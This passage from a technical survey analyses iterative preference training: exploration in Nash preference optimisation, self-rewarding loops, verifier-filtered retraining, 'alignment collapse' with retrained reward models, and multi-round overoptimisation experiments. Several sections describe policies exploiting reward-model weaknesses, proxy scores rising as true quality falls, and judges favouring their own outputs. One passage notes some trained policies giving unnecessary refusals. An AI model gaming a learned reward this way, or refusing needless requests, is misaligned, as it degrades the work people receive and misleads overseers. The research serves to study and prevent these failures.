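The highest value of J attainable under r̂ is β log Z, so the added term favours rewards under which a large improvement over the reference policy is possible. Among rewards that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO tends to select the most optimistic, and the resulting policy tries the responses that would have to be good for that reward to be correct.

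### When sampling from the current policy is not enough

Preference games have no single value to estimate optimistically. Many methods for these games simply sample both responses from the current policy. Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) does this and fits a mirror-descent update to the resulting labels with a squared loss. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* proves that the number of samples INPO needs can grow exponentially as β falls.

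The proof uses three responses. Response a always beats b, b always beats c, and a ties with c. The reference policy produces a and c with probability e^(−1/(4β)) each, and otherwise b. As long as INPO samples only b, it compares b with itself. Its loss is then the same for every policy, so it may keep the reference policy. With n pairs per round, the chance of seeing a or c in a given round is at most 4n e^(−1/(4β)). If

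4n(T + 1) ≤ δe^(1/(4β)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the policy never moves.

| β | Initial probability of a | Total pairs with at least a 90% chance of no progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7% | up to 3 |
| 0.02 | 4 in a million | up to 6,700 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 70 billion | up to 1.8 billion |

Staying at the reference policy leaves the model exploitable. At β = 0.05, the regularised Nash policy produces about 77% a, 9% b and 14% c. The paper bounds the duality gap from below by 2β KL(π_ref‖π*), where π* is the Nash policy. This bound is constant over rounds but shrinks as β falls. Direct calculation gives a stronger result when opponents can be any policy. The reference policy's regularised exploitability is then 0.24 at β = 0.05 and approaches ¼ for smaller β. The labels contain no errors, and the preference signal is exact on every response INPO samples.

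The reference policy in this construction changes with β. For a fixed reference policy, lowering β makes a rare response matter more, because the Nash policy can raise its probability by a factor of up to e^(1/β), but it doesn't make the response harder to find. How often this happens in practice depends on whether language models have much better responses that they almost never produce.

### Exploration in Nash optimisation

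The same paper proposes *exploratory Nash preference optimisation* (ENPO), which changes both the data and the update:

- One response in each new pair comes from an earlier policy and the other from an *explorer*. ENPO then estimates the win rate of every response collected so far against the current policy.
- The new policy minimises INPO's kind of squared loss plus a term that rewards high probability on the previous policy's own samples. This term keeps the update close to the previous policy.
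- The next explorer is the policy on which some alternative could disagree most with the new policy, relative to their disagreement on past pairs.

In the three-response example, the squared loss does not distinguish between the policies while the data contain only b. The explorer can still find a policy on which they disagree, which leads it towards a or c.

ENPO's regret over T rounds grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, so the exploitability of the best or average policy falls as 1/√T. The theorem assumes that the policy class contains almost every exact mirror-descent update. Its bound has roughly 1/β² in place of the exponential, and a coefficient for the complexity of the policy class.

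ENPO needs very large batches. In round t, it compares each of t(t + 1) stored responses with t fresh samples from the current policy, which takes about a million comparisons in round 100 and 26 million over the first 100 rounds. Halving the bound on exploitability takes four times as many rounds and about 256 times as many comparisons. The bound also has large constants. At β = 0.01 it is not useful until after more than 10^15 rounds, whereas e^(1/(4β)) is only 7 × 10^10. The theoretical advantage over the exponential therefore appears only for much smaller β. The paper leaves smaller batches to future work, and its language-model experiments use a simplified version of the algorithm.

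A second algorithm, BENPO, keeps the sum of the duality gaps over T rounds below a constant times

d log(T|𝒫|/δ)/β,

where d is again an eluder coefficient. The average gap then falls almost as fast as 1/T. In return, BENPO has to fit an explicit preference model, solve the regularised game exactly in each round, compute best responses and search the possible responses to each prompt for the most uncertain one. Whether logarithmic regret is possible without an exact game solver remains open.

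### Doing without exploration

Wu and colleagues use no deliberate exploration. Their *greedy sampling* fits a preference model to all the data, uses the model's regularised Nash policy without adjustment, and compares one response from that policy with one from the fixed reference. The total regularised exploitability still grows only as log T. The reference policy gives every response that matters at least e^(−1/β) times its probability under the Nash policy, so its samples eventually cover all of these responses. The growth is this slow because the loss depends on the squared error, as in the one-round analysis.

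The drawback is a factor of e^(1/β) in the bound. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the exponent as 9/β. Wu and colleagues also obtain a fast offline rate for general preferences when the data cover a single policy, which seems to contradict the impossibility result of Huang and colleagues. The KL penalty probably explains the difference, because it keeps every relevant opponent within a factor of e^(1/β) of the reference policy. In the example with X, Y and Z, Z has probability zero under the data, so it could not enter the regularised game.

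Lee and colleagues remove the exponential by restricting the preferences. Each response has a feature vector φ with d entries, and

P(y ≻ y′) = μ(φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y′)),

where μ is now a link function such as the sigmoid, and Θ is a matrix whose entries change sign when rows and columns swap places. Such a model can represent cycles. Three unit vectors at angles of 120 degrees, with Θ a quarter turn, give rock-paper-scissors with win rates of 70%. Lee and colleagues prove that exploitability is at most proportional to the squared error in Θ, not only for the KL penalty but for any strongly convex one.

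The next table compares the regret bounds, leaving out constants and measures of model complexity.

| Method | Growth over T rounds | Factor from β | Factor at β = 0.1 | Factor at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENPO | √T | 1/β² | 100 | 10,000 |
| BENPO | log T | 1/β | 10 | 100 |
| Greedy sampling, general preferences | log T | e^(1/β) | 22,026 | 3 × 10^43 |
| Greedy sampling, bilinear preferences | (log T)² | 1/β | 10 | 100 |

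The bound in the last row also contains the factor d⁴/C_min. Lee and colleagues assume that the developer has an exploration policy that covers every direction in feature space, and C_min measures how well it covers the least-covered direction. With d features, C_min is at most 1/d, so ten features give a factor of at least 100,000. The factor can also grow exponentially in 1/β. If each response in the INPO example has its own feature and the developer explores with the reference policy, C_min is e^(−1/(4β)). The bound for bilinear preferences is therefore most useful when the developer can already produce varied responses, for instance by sampling from several models.

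Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that these bounds use too strict a criterion. They measure how close the whole policy is to the regularised optimum, but a developer who uses the reward model to pick one answer needs only the top-ranked response to be right. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and every candidate reward separates its best response from the rest by a minimum margin, the total loss from wrong top choices stays bounded however many rounds the developer runs. The sampling policy never rules out a response that the reference policy can produce, so the chance of a wrong top choice eventually shrinks fast enough to keep the total finite. The analysis again relies on an exponential density-ratio bound, e^(2B/β) for rewards between −B and B, so the total may still be very large. The margin assumption is also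 hard to defend for language, where slightly rewording the best answer should barely change its reward.

These online guarantees all assume that the new comparisons come from the true preference oracle. In practice, a fixed preference model often provides them instead. Exploration that favors unusual responses then moves the policy toward the responses least covered by that model's training data, and more queries only reproduce the model's errors.

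## Preference models whose errors depend on the policy

In many training loops, the policy affects how its own outputs are evaluated. If a model grades its own answers, every update to the policy changes the grades. If a developer filters the policy's outputs and trains on the rest, the filter can only choose among responses the policy already gives. And if the developer retrains the reward model each round, the new data come from a policy that may have learned to exploit the previous reward model's weaknesses.

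### A model that scores its own answers

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a loop with no outside judge. In each round, the policy answers n prompts twice, and the reward for a response is its own log-probability, log π_t(y). A regression version of DPO then fits the next policy, with π_t as the reference policy. Inserting this reward into the closed form gives the exact update

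π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(log π_t(y)/β) = π_t(y)^(1+1/β).

Each round multiplies all log-odds by 1 + 1/β, so likely responses become more likely and the ranking never changes. The table shows this update for the three explanations of the sky, with β = 1. The true reward uses the earlier scores of 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C.

| Round | A | B | C | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.10 |
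| 1 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% | 1.13 |
| 2 | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% | 1.09 |
| 3 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 1.02 |

The true reward rises at first because the share of C, the worst response, falls by more than half by the second round. The reward then falls because B, the best response, disappears too. The policy ends up always producing A, only because A was the most common response at the start.

### What the self-rewarding theorem guarantees

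With finite samples, one round may fail to make the policy confident. Fu and colleagues measure the difficulty by the *policy condition number*

κ_0 = the average over prompts of 1/π_0(y*),

where y* is the initial policy's most likely response. (This κ_0 is unrelated to the penalty strength κ.) It is also the coverage coefficient from the previous section for a policy that always gives y*. If the top response has a probability of 2% on every prompt, κ_0 is 50. For 200-token answers in which each token has a probability of 0.9, it is about 1.4 billion.

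A round fails on a prompt if the new policy gives its own top response a probability of at most ½. Fu and colleagues prove that for some problems, every self-rewarding algorithm fails on a share of prompts of at least the order of

√(κ_0 log|Π|/n),

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. With κ_0 = 50 and n = 10,000, this is 7%, leaving out the logarithm and constants.

The threshold of ½ matters for *greedy decoding*, which picks the most likely token at each step. If an answer's total probability exceeds ½, each of its tokens has a probability above ½ given the previous ones, so greedy decoding always finds it. Below ½, greedy decoding can miss the most likely answer. For example, if one answer starts with "Blue" and has a probability of 0.4, while two others start with "Sunlight" and have 0.3 each, greedy decoding starts with "Sunlight".

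The guarantee for several rounds uses two further constants. The minimum confidence c is the smallest probability that any policy in the run gives its top response on any prompt. The margin M is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up. The theorem also assumes that the policy class contains the exact solution of the regularised problem, and that β is at most of order 1/√n. After T rounds, the share of prompts on which the final policy gives its top response a probability of at most 1 − δ is then at most of the order of

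(1/(Mδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ_0/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ].

The 1/√n comes from the regression error on sampled responses, and coverage of the top response adds a factor of √κ_t. Every unit of probability that the new policy puts on other responses lowers its average reward by at least M, so M appears in the denominator. In the recursion, κ_{t+1} depends on κ_t only through √κ_t and log κ_t, so the influence of κ_0 shrinks exponentially over the rounds.

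Suppose n = 10,000, κ_0 = 50, c = 0.01, δ = ½ and the top response is always at least twice as likely as the runner-up. Without constants and logarithms, the bound is 49% after one round, 35% after two and 31% after three, and it levels off at 29%.

More rounds can improve this bound by at most a factor of two, because the initial-model term is never larger than the lasting term. The minimum confidence covers round 0, so κ_0 is at most 1/c. A weak initial policy still affects the bound through c. If its top answer to some prompt has a probability of one in a billion, the bound stays above 100% until n reaches about 8 billion per round, however many rounds the developer runs.

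### Confidence without correctness

The theorem makes no assumption about the judge's bias because it defines success as the policy becoming confident in its own top response, whether or not that response is correct. The exact update amplifies whatever ranking the initial model has, so Fu and colleagues go too far in describing the result as a safeguard against a flawed initial model amplifying its own biases.

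Self-rewarding can still improve a model whose most likely answers are better than its typical ones. Suppose the correct answer is the most likely one on 70% of mathematics problems, but a random sample is correct only 40% of the time. Concentrating the policy on its most likely answers raises the accuracy of its samples to 70%. Further rounds can raise it above that only through chance errors in the updates. A developer who could find the most likely answer to each problem would get the same 70% without training.

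With β of order 1/√n, exact updates would also converge almost immediately. At β = 0.01, a single update raises all probabilities to the power of 101, which leaves A about 10^22 times as likely as B in the sky example. The theorem therefore requires several rounds only because finite samples introduce errors.

### Self-preference in a judge that also measures quality

Practical self-rewarding systems often ask the model to grade its answers in words, so the grades can contain information about quality. Such judges may still favour their own outputs, which researchers call *self-preference bias*. A simple way to model it is a score of

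r(y) + b log π_t(y),

where r is the true reward and b is the strength of the self-preference. Fu and colleagues analyse the extreme case in which only the second term remains.

With a fixed reference policy, inserting this score into the earlier log-policy recursion gives a stable solution if b is below β:

log π(y) = (β log π_ref(y) + r(y))/(β − b) + constant.

The denominator would be β without self-preference, so self-preference makes the policy more extreme but leaves the order of the responses unchanged. It also amplifies other errors. A constant judge error e shifts the log-probability by e/(β − b) instead of e/β, which is twice as much when β = 0.1 and b = 0.05. If b is above β, the policy keeps getting more extreme.

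With a reference that the developer refreshes every round, self-preference can change which response wins. The policy ends up producing the response with the highest value of

r(y) + b log π_0(y).

The initial policy's effect never fades here, and it is hard to overcome when answers are long. If one 200-token answer is initially e^25 times as likely as another that is better by one point, the updates favor the worse answer whenever b exceeds 0.04. A developer can check for this problem by testing whether the judge's errors, measured against human labels, increase with the log-probability the policy assigns to an answer.

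### A fixed verifier and its centre

An outside verifier can supply information the policy lacks. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which a model generates data, a fixed verifier accepts or rejects each item, and the developer retrains the model only on the accepted items. Without verification, such loops can cause *model collapse*, in which a model deteriorates as it trains on its own outputs.

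Their simplest example is a model that has to learn the mean of a normal distribution with known standard deviation s. The initial estimate m_0 is the average of a few real observations. In round k, the model draws values from a normal distribution with mean m_k, the verifier accepts those between a and b, and the average of the accepted values becomes m_{k+1}. This gives the recursion

m_{k+1} = T(m_k) + noise, where T(m) = E[X | a ≤ X ≤ b] for X with mean m.

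A small change in m changes T(m) by v/s² times that amount, where v is the variance of the accepted values. Cutting off both tails makes v smaller than s², so this factor is at most some ρ below 1. The update is therefore a contraction, and its only fixed point is the midpoint of the interval, where the verifier cuts off equal amounts on both sides. Yi and colleagues call the corresponding point in their general model the verifier's *knowledge center*.

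The general model is a linear regression with p unknown coefficients. The verifier accepts a data point if its value is close enough to the one predicted by the verifier's own coefficients, θ_c. For synthetic inputs along p perpendicular directions, the problem splits into p copies of the simple example, and the estimate after k rounds satisfies

E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + p s² (ρ^(2k−1)/n_0 + … + ρ/n_{k−1}).

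Here n_j is the number of accepted points per direction in each batch. The first term is the remaining initial error, and the second comes from sampling noise. If the batches grow without limit, both disappear and the estimate converges to θ_c. The true coefficients do not appear in the bound. A stricter verifier gives a smaller ρ, which speeds up convergence without changing the limit.

### Why early gains can disappear

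Suppose the true mean is 0, s is 1 and the initial estimate comes from 25 observations, so its standard error is 0.2. The verifier accepts values between −1.75 and 2.25. Its centre is 0.25, and ρ is 0.77. With unlimited synthetic data, the typical error changes roughly as follows:

| Round | Random error left from the start | Bias from the verifier | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
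| 1 | 0.155 | 0.057 | 0.165 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.100 | 0.156 |
| 6 | 0.043 | 0.196 | 0.201 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.231 | 0.231 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Two rounds reduce the error by a fifth, but the gain disappears by round six. At first, the verifier removes random error caused by the small initial sample faster than it adds bias. In the long run, it helps only if its bias is smaller than the initial model's typical error. Here, a single round would help for any bias up to about 2.8 standard errors, so a successful first round is weak evidence that further rounds will help.

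If the verifier's filter is one-sided and rejects only values that are too low, every round pushes the mean upwards, and Yi and colleagues prove that the estimate drifts without limit. The drift slows once few samples fall below the cut-off. When the mean is two standard deviations above the cut-off, one round raises it by 0.055 standard deviations. When it is four above, one round raises it by about 0.0001.

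The convergence result also depends on a detail that may not hold for language models. The normal model keeps the same spread after every round, so it keeps producing values that the verifier rejects. A policy that can represent any distribution would instead follow

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · (probability that the verifier accepts y).

If the verifier always accepts or always rejects a given response, one exact round removes every rejected response and further rounds change nothing, so the average in the example would stay at its value after the first round. The accepted responses would permanently keep their relative probabilities from the initial policy. Real networks are somewhere in between, because training on accepted responses also changes the probabilities of similar responses.

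### Experiments with filtered data

In simulated regressions with a biased verifier, the estimate reached the verifier's centre after 60 rounds, as the theory predicts. With an unbiased verifier, filtered retraining consistently did better than retraining on unfiltered data.

Yi and colleagues also trained a variational autoencoder, a type of image generator, on 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. A separate network trained to distinguish real digits from generated ones served as the verifier, and each round kept the 10% of images per digit that it rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, 40 rounds reduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, to 21.2. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 images reached 17.6. Most of the information behind the improvement therefore came from the verifier's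 much larger dataset. With weaker verifiers, the images stopped improving early or got worse. When the generator started with all 60,000 images, filtering no longer improved it but prevented the collapse that occurred without filtering.

The predicted reversal also appeared in the negative evidence lower bound, which reflects how well the generator accounts for real test images (lower is better). It improved for roughly 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened. After 50 rounds it was near 111, compared with 92 for the generator trained on all the real data. Adding 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 images per round changed how fast this happened but not the final level. The generated digits kept looking sharper even as the measure worsened. The verifier checked only how real each image looked, and a generator can score well on that while leaving out unusual handwriting.

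In a language experiment, a model with 135 million parameters summarised news articles over 15 rounds. Each round kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written references. Performance rose and then levelled off, while unfiltered retraining brought no clear gain. The filter used the same measure as the final test and compared each summary with the correct reference, so the experiment shows the benefit of a good verifier but does not test the effect of a biased one. Like the MNIST experiment, it kept the best fraction of outputs instead of applying a fixed standard. Such a filter becomes stricter as the model improves, which can sustain progress for more rounds.

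### A reward model trained on the policy's outputs

Retraining the reward model on new labels should remove the fixed bias. But Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining can create a different problem, because the policy determines which data the reward model learns from.

Let θ be the parameters of the policy and φ those of the reward model. Retraining on responses from policy θ gives the parameters φ*(θ) that minimise the reward model's loss L. The policy's regularised objective after retraining is therefore J(θ, φ*(θ)), and the chain rule splits its gradient into two terms:

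dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ), where dφ*/dθ = −H^(−1) ∂²L/∂φ∂θ.

H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to φ. The first term is the standard policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second, the *steering term*, measures how a change in the policy would change the retrained reward model and hence the policy's score. Standard methods such as PPO omit the steering term.

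For a reward model trained with squared error on the true utility U(y) of single responses, including the steering term is equivalent to replacing the learned reward r̂(y) with

r̂(y) − k(y) · (r̂(y) − U(y)).

The factor k(y) measures how strongly extra training on y would affect the average score of the policy's responses. If k(y) is positive, the correction lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones. If the reward model is flexible enough to match U exactly and training finishes, r̂ − U is zero and so is the correction. The problem therefore arises only when the reward model is too simple, has too little data or has not finished training.

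It is not obvious that a policy which anticipates retraining should be better aligned, since it still maximises a learned reward and might steer the reward model towards higher scores. In the squared-error case, a short argument rules this out. If the reward model has a freely adjustable constant, minimising its loss makes its average error on the training responses zero. Those responses come from the current policy, so

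E_π[r̂] = E_π[U].

The policy's average score after retraining equals its true average utility, even if the reward model is crude. For a linear reward model, k(y) is 1 and the corrected reward is U(y). The argument does not apply to comparisons, because adding a constant to all scores does not change how any two responses compare. The Bradley–Terry version of the correction therefore has less theoretical support.

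### A policy that never leaves its starting line

The gradient split shows what standard training ignores but does not prove that ignoring it leads to failure. For that, Gauthier and colleagues analyse an example with a linear reward model. A response is a vector y, its learned reward is w·y, and a cost of β‖y‖²/2 takes the place of the KL penalty. True utility has a single peak:

U(y) = 10 exp(−0.3 ‖y − y_best‖²).

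The exact policy update is y = w/β, so the response always points in the same direction as w. The reward model then takes a gradient step on this response:

w_new = w + (learning rate) · (U(y) − w·y) · y.

The step is a multiple of y, so w keeps its direction too. The policy's outputs all stay on the initial line, so the reward model never receives data that would change w's direction, and any initial error in that direction is permanent.

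Even when the policy moves in the right direction, it goes too far. Retraining stops changing w when the reward model scores the current response correctly, so that w·y = U(y). But a linear model always predicts that a response farther along w is better. The paper's simulation uses β = 0.2. With that value, a best response at distance 3.46 from the origin, small initial scores and a low learning rate, the policy settles at distance 4.99, where utility is only 4.98 out of 10. Maximising the true utility minus the same penalty would give a utility of 9.96. If the initial direction is also off by 22 degrees, about what the random errors in the simulation produce, the final utility is about 3.9.

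Gauthier and colleagues call this kind of failure *alignment collapse*. In the example, the reward model scores the policy's response without error, but the policy update depends on how the score changes near that response. The outcome also depends on the policy giving only one response per round. Random variation between responses would provide some information about other directions, although a linear model still could not represent the peak.

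### Capacity and old data

Gauthier and colleagues tested less extreme cases with a small neural network as the reward model, in a ten-dimensional version of the problem with some random exploration. Each of the 4,000 rounds added five new responses to a buffer holding the latest 50. When the network had two hidden layers of 32 units each, standard training first moved towards the best response and then away from it. With 256 units per layer, this collapse largely disappeared.

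Keeping the full history of responses also helped. With it, standard training approached the optimum even with the small network, whereas increasing the buffer from 1 to 500 responses did not reliably prevent collapse. A buffer of 500 covers only the last 100 rounds, so the reward model can forget what it learned from the older responses that led the policy to leave a region. Both remedies are simpler than changing the policy's objective, and any correction should be compared with them.

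### Foresighted policy optimisation

The proposed correction, *foresighted policy optimisation* (FPO), adds an approximate steering term to the policy's objective. Inverting H is too expensive for a large model, so Gauthier and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix. They also consider only how training on a response changes the score of that same response. For squared error, the term becomes

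−(r̂(y) − U(y)) · ‖∇_φ r̂(y)‖².

This *relaxed* version kept the policy close to the best response in the small experiments. However, it uses the true utility U, which the developer would not normally know. The *lookahead* version estimates the error from two successive reward models, using

r̂_t(y) − r̂_{t−1}(y).

If retraining the reward model has just lowered a response's score, the response was probably overrated and may still be. This check works only if the latest training data include similar examples. Otherwise, retraining will not change the score much, however wrong it is.

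### The Llama experiment

Gauthier and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 rounds, with one prompt per round. The policy generated eight short candidates, and the highest-scoring one became its next training example. The reward model was a smaller language model with only its final linear layer trainable. FPO added the Bradley–Terry form of its correction to the scores before choosing a candidate.

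After training, the larger model Qwen3.5-9B compared the policies' answers to all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

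The lookahead result is the one relevant to practice, and it is weak. Its win rate is 52.5%, counting ties as half a win. The one-sided p-value is 0.029, but a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method was trained only once, so the p-values do not account for variation between training runs. The lookahead estimate itself worked fairly well, matching the true sign of the reward model's error on 93% of candidates. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed near 49% for all three policies.

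The relaxed version did much better, but it received extra information when choosing candidates. The experiment took its "true" preferences from a frozen copy of the initial Llama model, which rated each response by its average log-probability per token. The labels treated as correct therefore favour responses typical of the initial policy, whether or not those responses are true. Relaxed FPO may have done better partly because it stayed closer to the initial model. A comparison with that model would help to settle this, but the results include only the three trained policies.

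Caution may also have contributed. The judge's instructions penalised confident false statements, and several of the published relaxed-FPO answers decline to give information, including one answer to an easy question about the United Arab Emirates. A stronger test would use human labels in training and count unnecessary refusals separately.

### How much depends on strong convexity

The formula for dφ*/dθ assumes that the reward model's loss is *strongly convex* in φ, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Strong convexity guarantees a single best φ and an invertible H, but the losses of large neural networks do not generally have this property. Gauthier and colleagues checked 81 points during training in the small neural-network experiment, and the loss curved downwards in at least one direction at every point.

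They also compared the correction that uses H^(−1) with the one that uses the identity matrix. The resulting policy gradients pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. This supports using the identity matrix as an approximation that takes less compute. It doesn't validate the formula itself, because H^(−1) no longer describes the effect of retraining when the loss is not at a minimum. A more direct test would change the policy slightly, retrain the reward model and compare the actual change in scores with the predicted one.

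The evidence for collapse does not depend on this assumption, because the linear example tracks each update explicitly and the neural-network runs show the failure directly. In the Llama experiment, training only the final layer makes the loss convex, and a small penalty on large weights would make it strongly convex. That experiment differs more seriously from the theory in its training schedule. The theory assumes the reward model finishes training before each policy update, but the experiment gave it one new comparison per round.

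### Start, data or judge

The starting point affects each loop differently. When the reward is the policy's own log-probability, each exact round multiplies the initial log-odds by 1 + 1/β. With the fixed verifier and the normal model, each round multiplies the initial distance from the verifier's centre by at most ρ < 1. In the linear example with a retrained reward model, the initial direction does not change.

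| Loop | What sets the final error | What more data can do |
|---|---|---|
| Own log-probability as reward | The initial policy's ranking | Make the policy more reliably confident |
| Fixed verifier, fixed spread | The verifier's bias | Remove sampling noise |
| Retrained linear reward model | The initial direction and the model's limited form | Correct the direction, if the data include responses off the line |

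A developer could investigate which case applies by running the same loop from two different initial policies. If the final policies differ, the result still depends on the initial policy, and more rounds of the same kind may not help. If the final policies agree but human labellers prefer other responses, the judge is the more likely cause, and new human comparisons should include responses from outside the loop.

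## What repeated rounds did in experiments with language models

A policy can keep raising a learned reward while its responses get worse, so an experiment with several rounds needs another measure of success, such as a separate judge, a benchmark or an answer key. Even then, a decline over rounds does not prove that errors have accumulated, because overly large policy updates or too much training can also cause one.

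### From one round to several

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic were the first to repeat the whole cycle to make the reward model more reliable, according to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025). Their reward model was unreliable on high-scoring responses because its data contained few of them, so they collected comparisons of responses from newer policies and retrained it. In each round, they restarted the policy from the same fine-tuned model.

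*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) measured what happens within a single round. Because human comparisons are expensive, a fixed "gold" reward model supplied the labels instead. A second reward model, the *proxy*, was trained on those labels, and the policy was optimised against the proxy. Past a certain point, the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern known as *overoptimisation*. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. In a course on RLHF, Lambert describes the same pattern in ordinary training runs, where the reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline.

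These results left open whether new comparisons remove overoptimisation or only postpone it.

### Four rounds with a gold judge

Wolf and colleagues extended the gold-judge design to four rounds. Their gold judge had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million, and the proxy reward models 70 or 160 million. In each round, the policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold judge chose the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices, then trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps to increase the score that model gave its answers. Every 300 steps, the gold judge also scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions. They ran nearly all configurations with eight random seeds.

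The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so a KL divergence of 200 lowered the reward by 0.02 points. The number of PPO steps probably limited how far the policy moved more than the penalty did.

The best configuration pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from the same fine-tuned model each time. In the first round, the gold score collapsed at KL divergences above about 200 and became negative. In the fourth, it stayed positive at high divergences, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Every round started from the same policy and used the same number of steps, so this is a fairly clean test of how the reward model's error changes over rounds. The improvement must have come from the reward model becoming more accurate.

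The gains became small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every configuration. Wolf and colleagues also rescaled the proxy and gold scores to the same mean and variance and compared their distributions. In every round, the distributions moved apart again at high KL divergences. This measure may understate the problem, because two reward models can have the same distribution of scores and still rank the responses differently.

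The gold judge gave each response a single score, so its preferences contained no cycles, and there were no human labelling mistakes. The experiment therefore covers errors from limited data, poor coverage and small reward models, but not errors in the labels.

### Why pooled data helped

By the fourth round, a developer can train the reward model on all 4,000 comparisons, on the latest 1,000, or on a mixed sample of 1,000 from all four rounds. Training on all 4,000 gave the highest gold scores, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. The mixed sample did only slightly better than the latest data, so the amount of data seems to have mattered more than its variety. But using all 4,000 also meant four times as many training steps, because each reward model was trained for five passes over its data.

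Old comparisons stay relevant if the policy restarts from the fine-tuned model each round, because it first gives responses similar to that model's and only later moves towards those of the previous round's final policy. The latest comparisons mainly cover the kind of responses it gives late in the round. Keeping the full history of comparisons also helped in the small-network experiments on alignment collapse.

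Combining the reward models from different rounds was less effective than combining their training data. When the reward models had 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or weights of all rounds' models gave no clear advantage over using the latest one. At 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked nearly as well as combining the data by the fourth round, but both methods require running every reward model during policy training.

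### Why old policies kept their errors

Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing from the previous round's policy. This policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A policy that restarted from the fine-tuned model, with comparisons sampled the same way, improved every round.

One reason is that the policy's responses became less varied. PPO learns only from responses that the policy still produces, and comparisons between similar responses carry little information. A better reward model may therefore fail to repair the policy, even if it scores the abandoned responses correctly. But comparing the continued policy with the restarted one does not completely isolate inherited error. After four rounds, the continued policy had taken 24,000 PPO steps in total, whereas the restarted one had taken 6,000 since its last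 reset. The KL penalty also pulled the continued policy towards its new starting point instead of the original one.

A compromise is to start each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final weights. If θ_k is the starting point of round k, Δ_k the change in weights during that round and w the weight on the final policy, then

θ_{k+1} = (1 − w)θ_k + w(θ_k + Δ_k) = θ_k + wΔ_k.

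Each round keeps a share w of its change, and later rounds do not reduce that share. This limits the damage from a bad round, but removing the damage requires a later update in the opposite direction. In the experiments, averaging steadily improved the gold score on average, but it could not recover the seeds that had overoptimised most. Averaging was more effective with the larger reward model.

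Restarting also has a drawback, since the policy has to relearn everything in each round. The rounds also may not converge. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem on *performative prediction*, the study of models that influence their own future data. The theorem shows that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining approaches a reward model that further retraining would leave unchanged. One condition is that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's responses, which PPO does not ensure.

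### Random flips in every round

*TPMM-DPO* tests the effect of label errors directly. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds of DPO, using each round's policy as the reference for the next. After the first round, UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, labeled which of the policy's new responses were better. The researchers then flipped a fixed share of the labels at random. GPT-4.1-nano, which took no part in the training, compared the final responses with those of the fine-tuned starting model. The table gives the win rates in percent.

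| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3 with merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

When more than half of the labels are flipped, the data favour the worse response, so even a policy that learned perfectly from them would get worse every round. This could explain the decline at 70%, which the paper attributes to noise that accumulates over rounds. At 50%, the labels contain no information, and the win rate stays near 50%.

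With 10% and 30% of labels flipped, the win rate fell in the third round, although the earlier recursion predicts that, without a fixed reference, random flips slow progress but do not reverse it. UltraRM, which supplied the labels before flipping, also scored the third-round policy lower than the second-round one (0.589 against 0.621 with 10% flips), so disagreement between the two judges does not explain the fall. The policy may have memorised some of the wrong labels, which an analysis of exact updates leaves out.

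The run without added flips kept improving, so the flips probably contributed to the decline. The experiment does not show how much of the damage came from earlier rounds, because the flip rate was the same in all three. A direct test would flip labels in only one round and track the effect through later rounds. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used a suitable kind of control for its noise test. The noisy and noise-free runs had the same initial model, stream of comparisons and evaluation data.

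### Merging policies from different rounds

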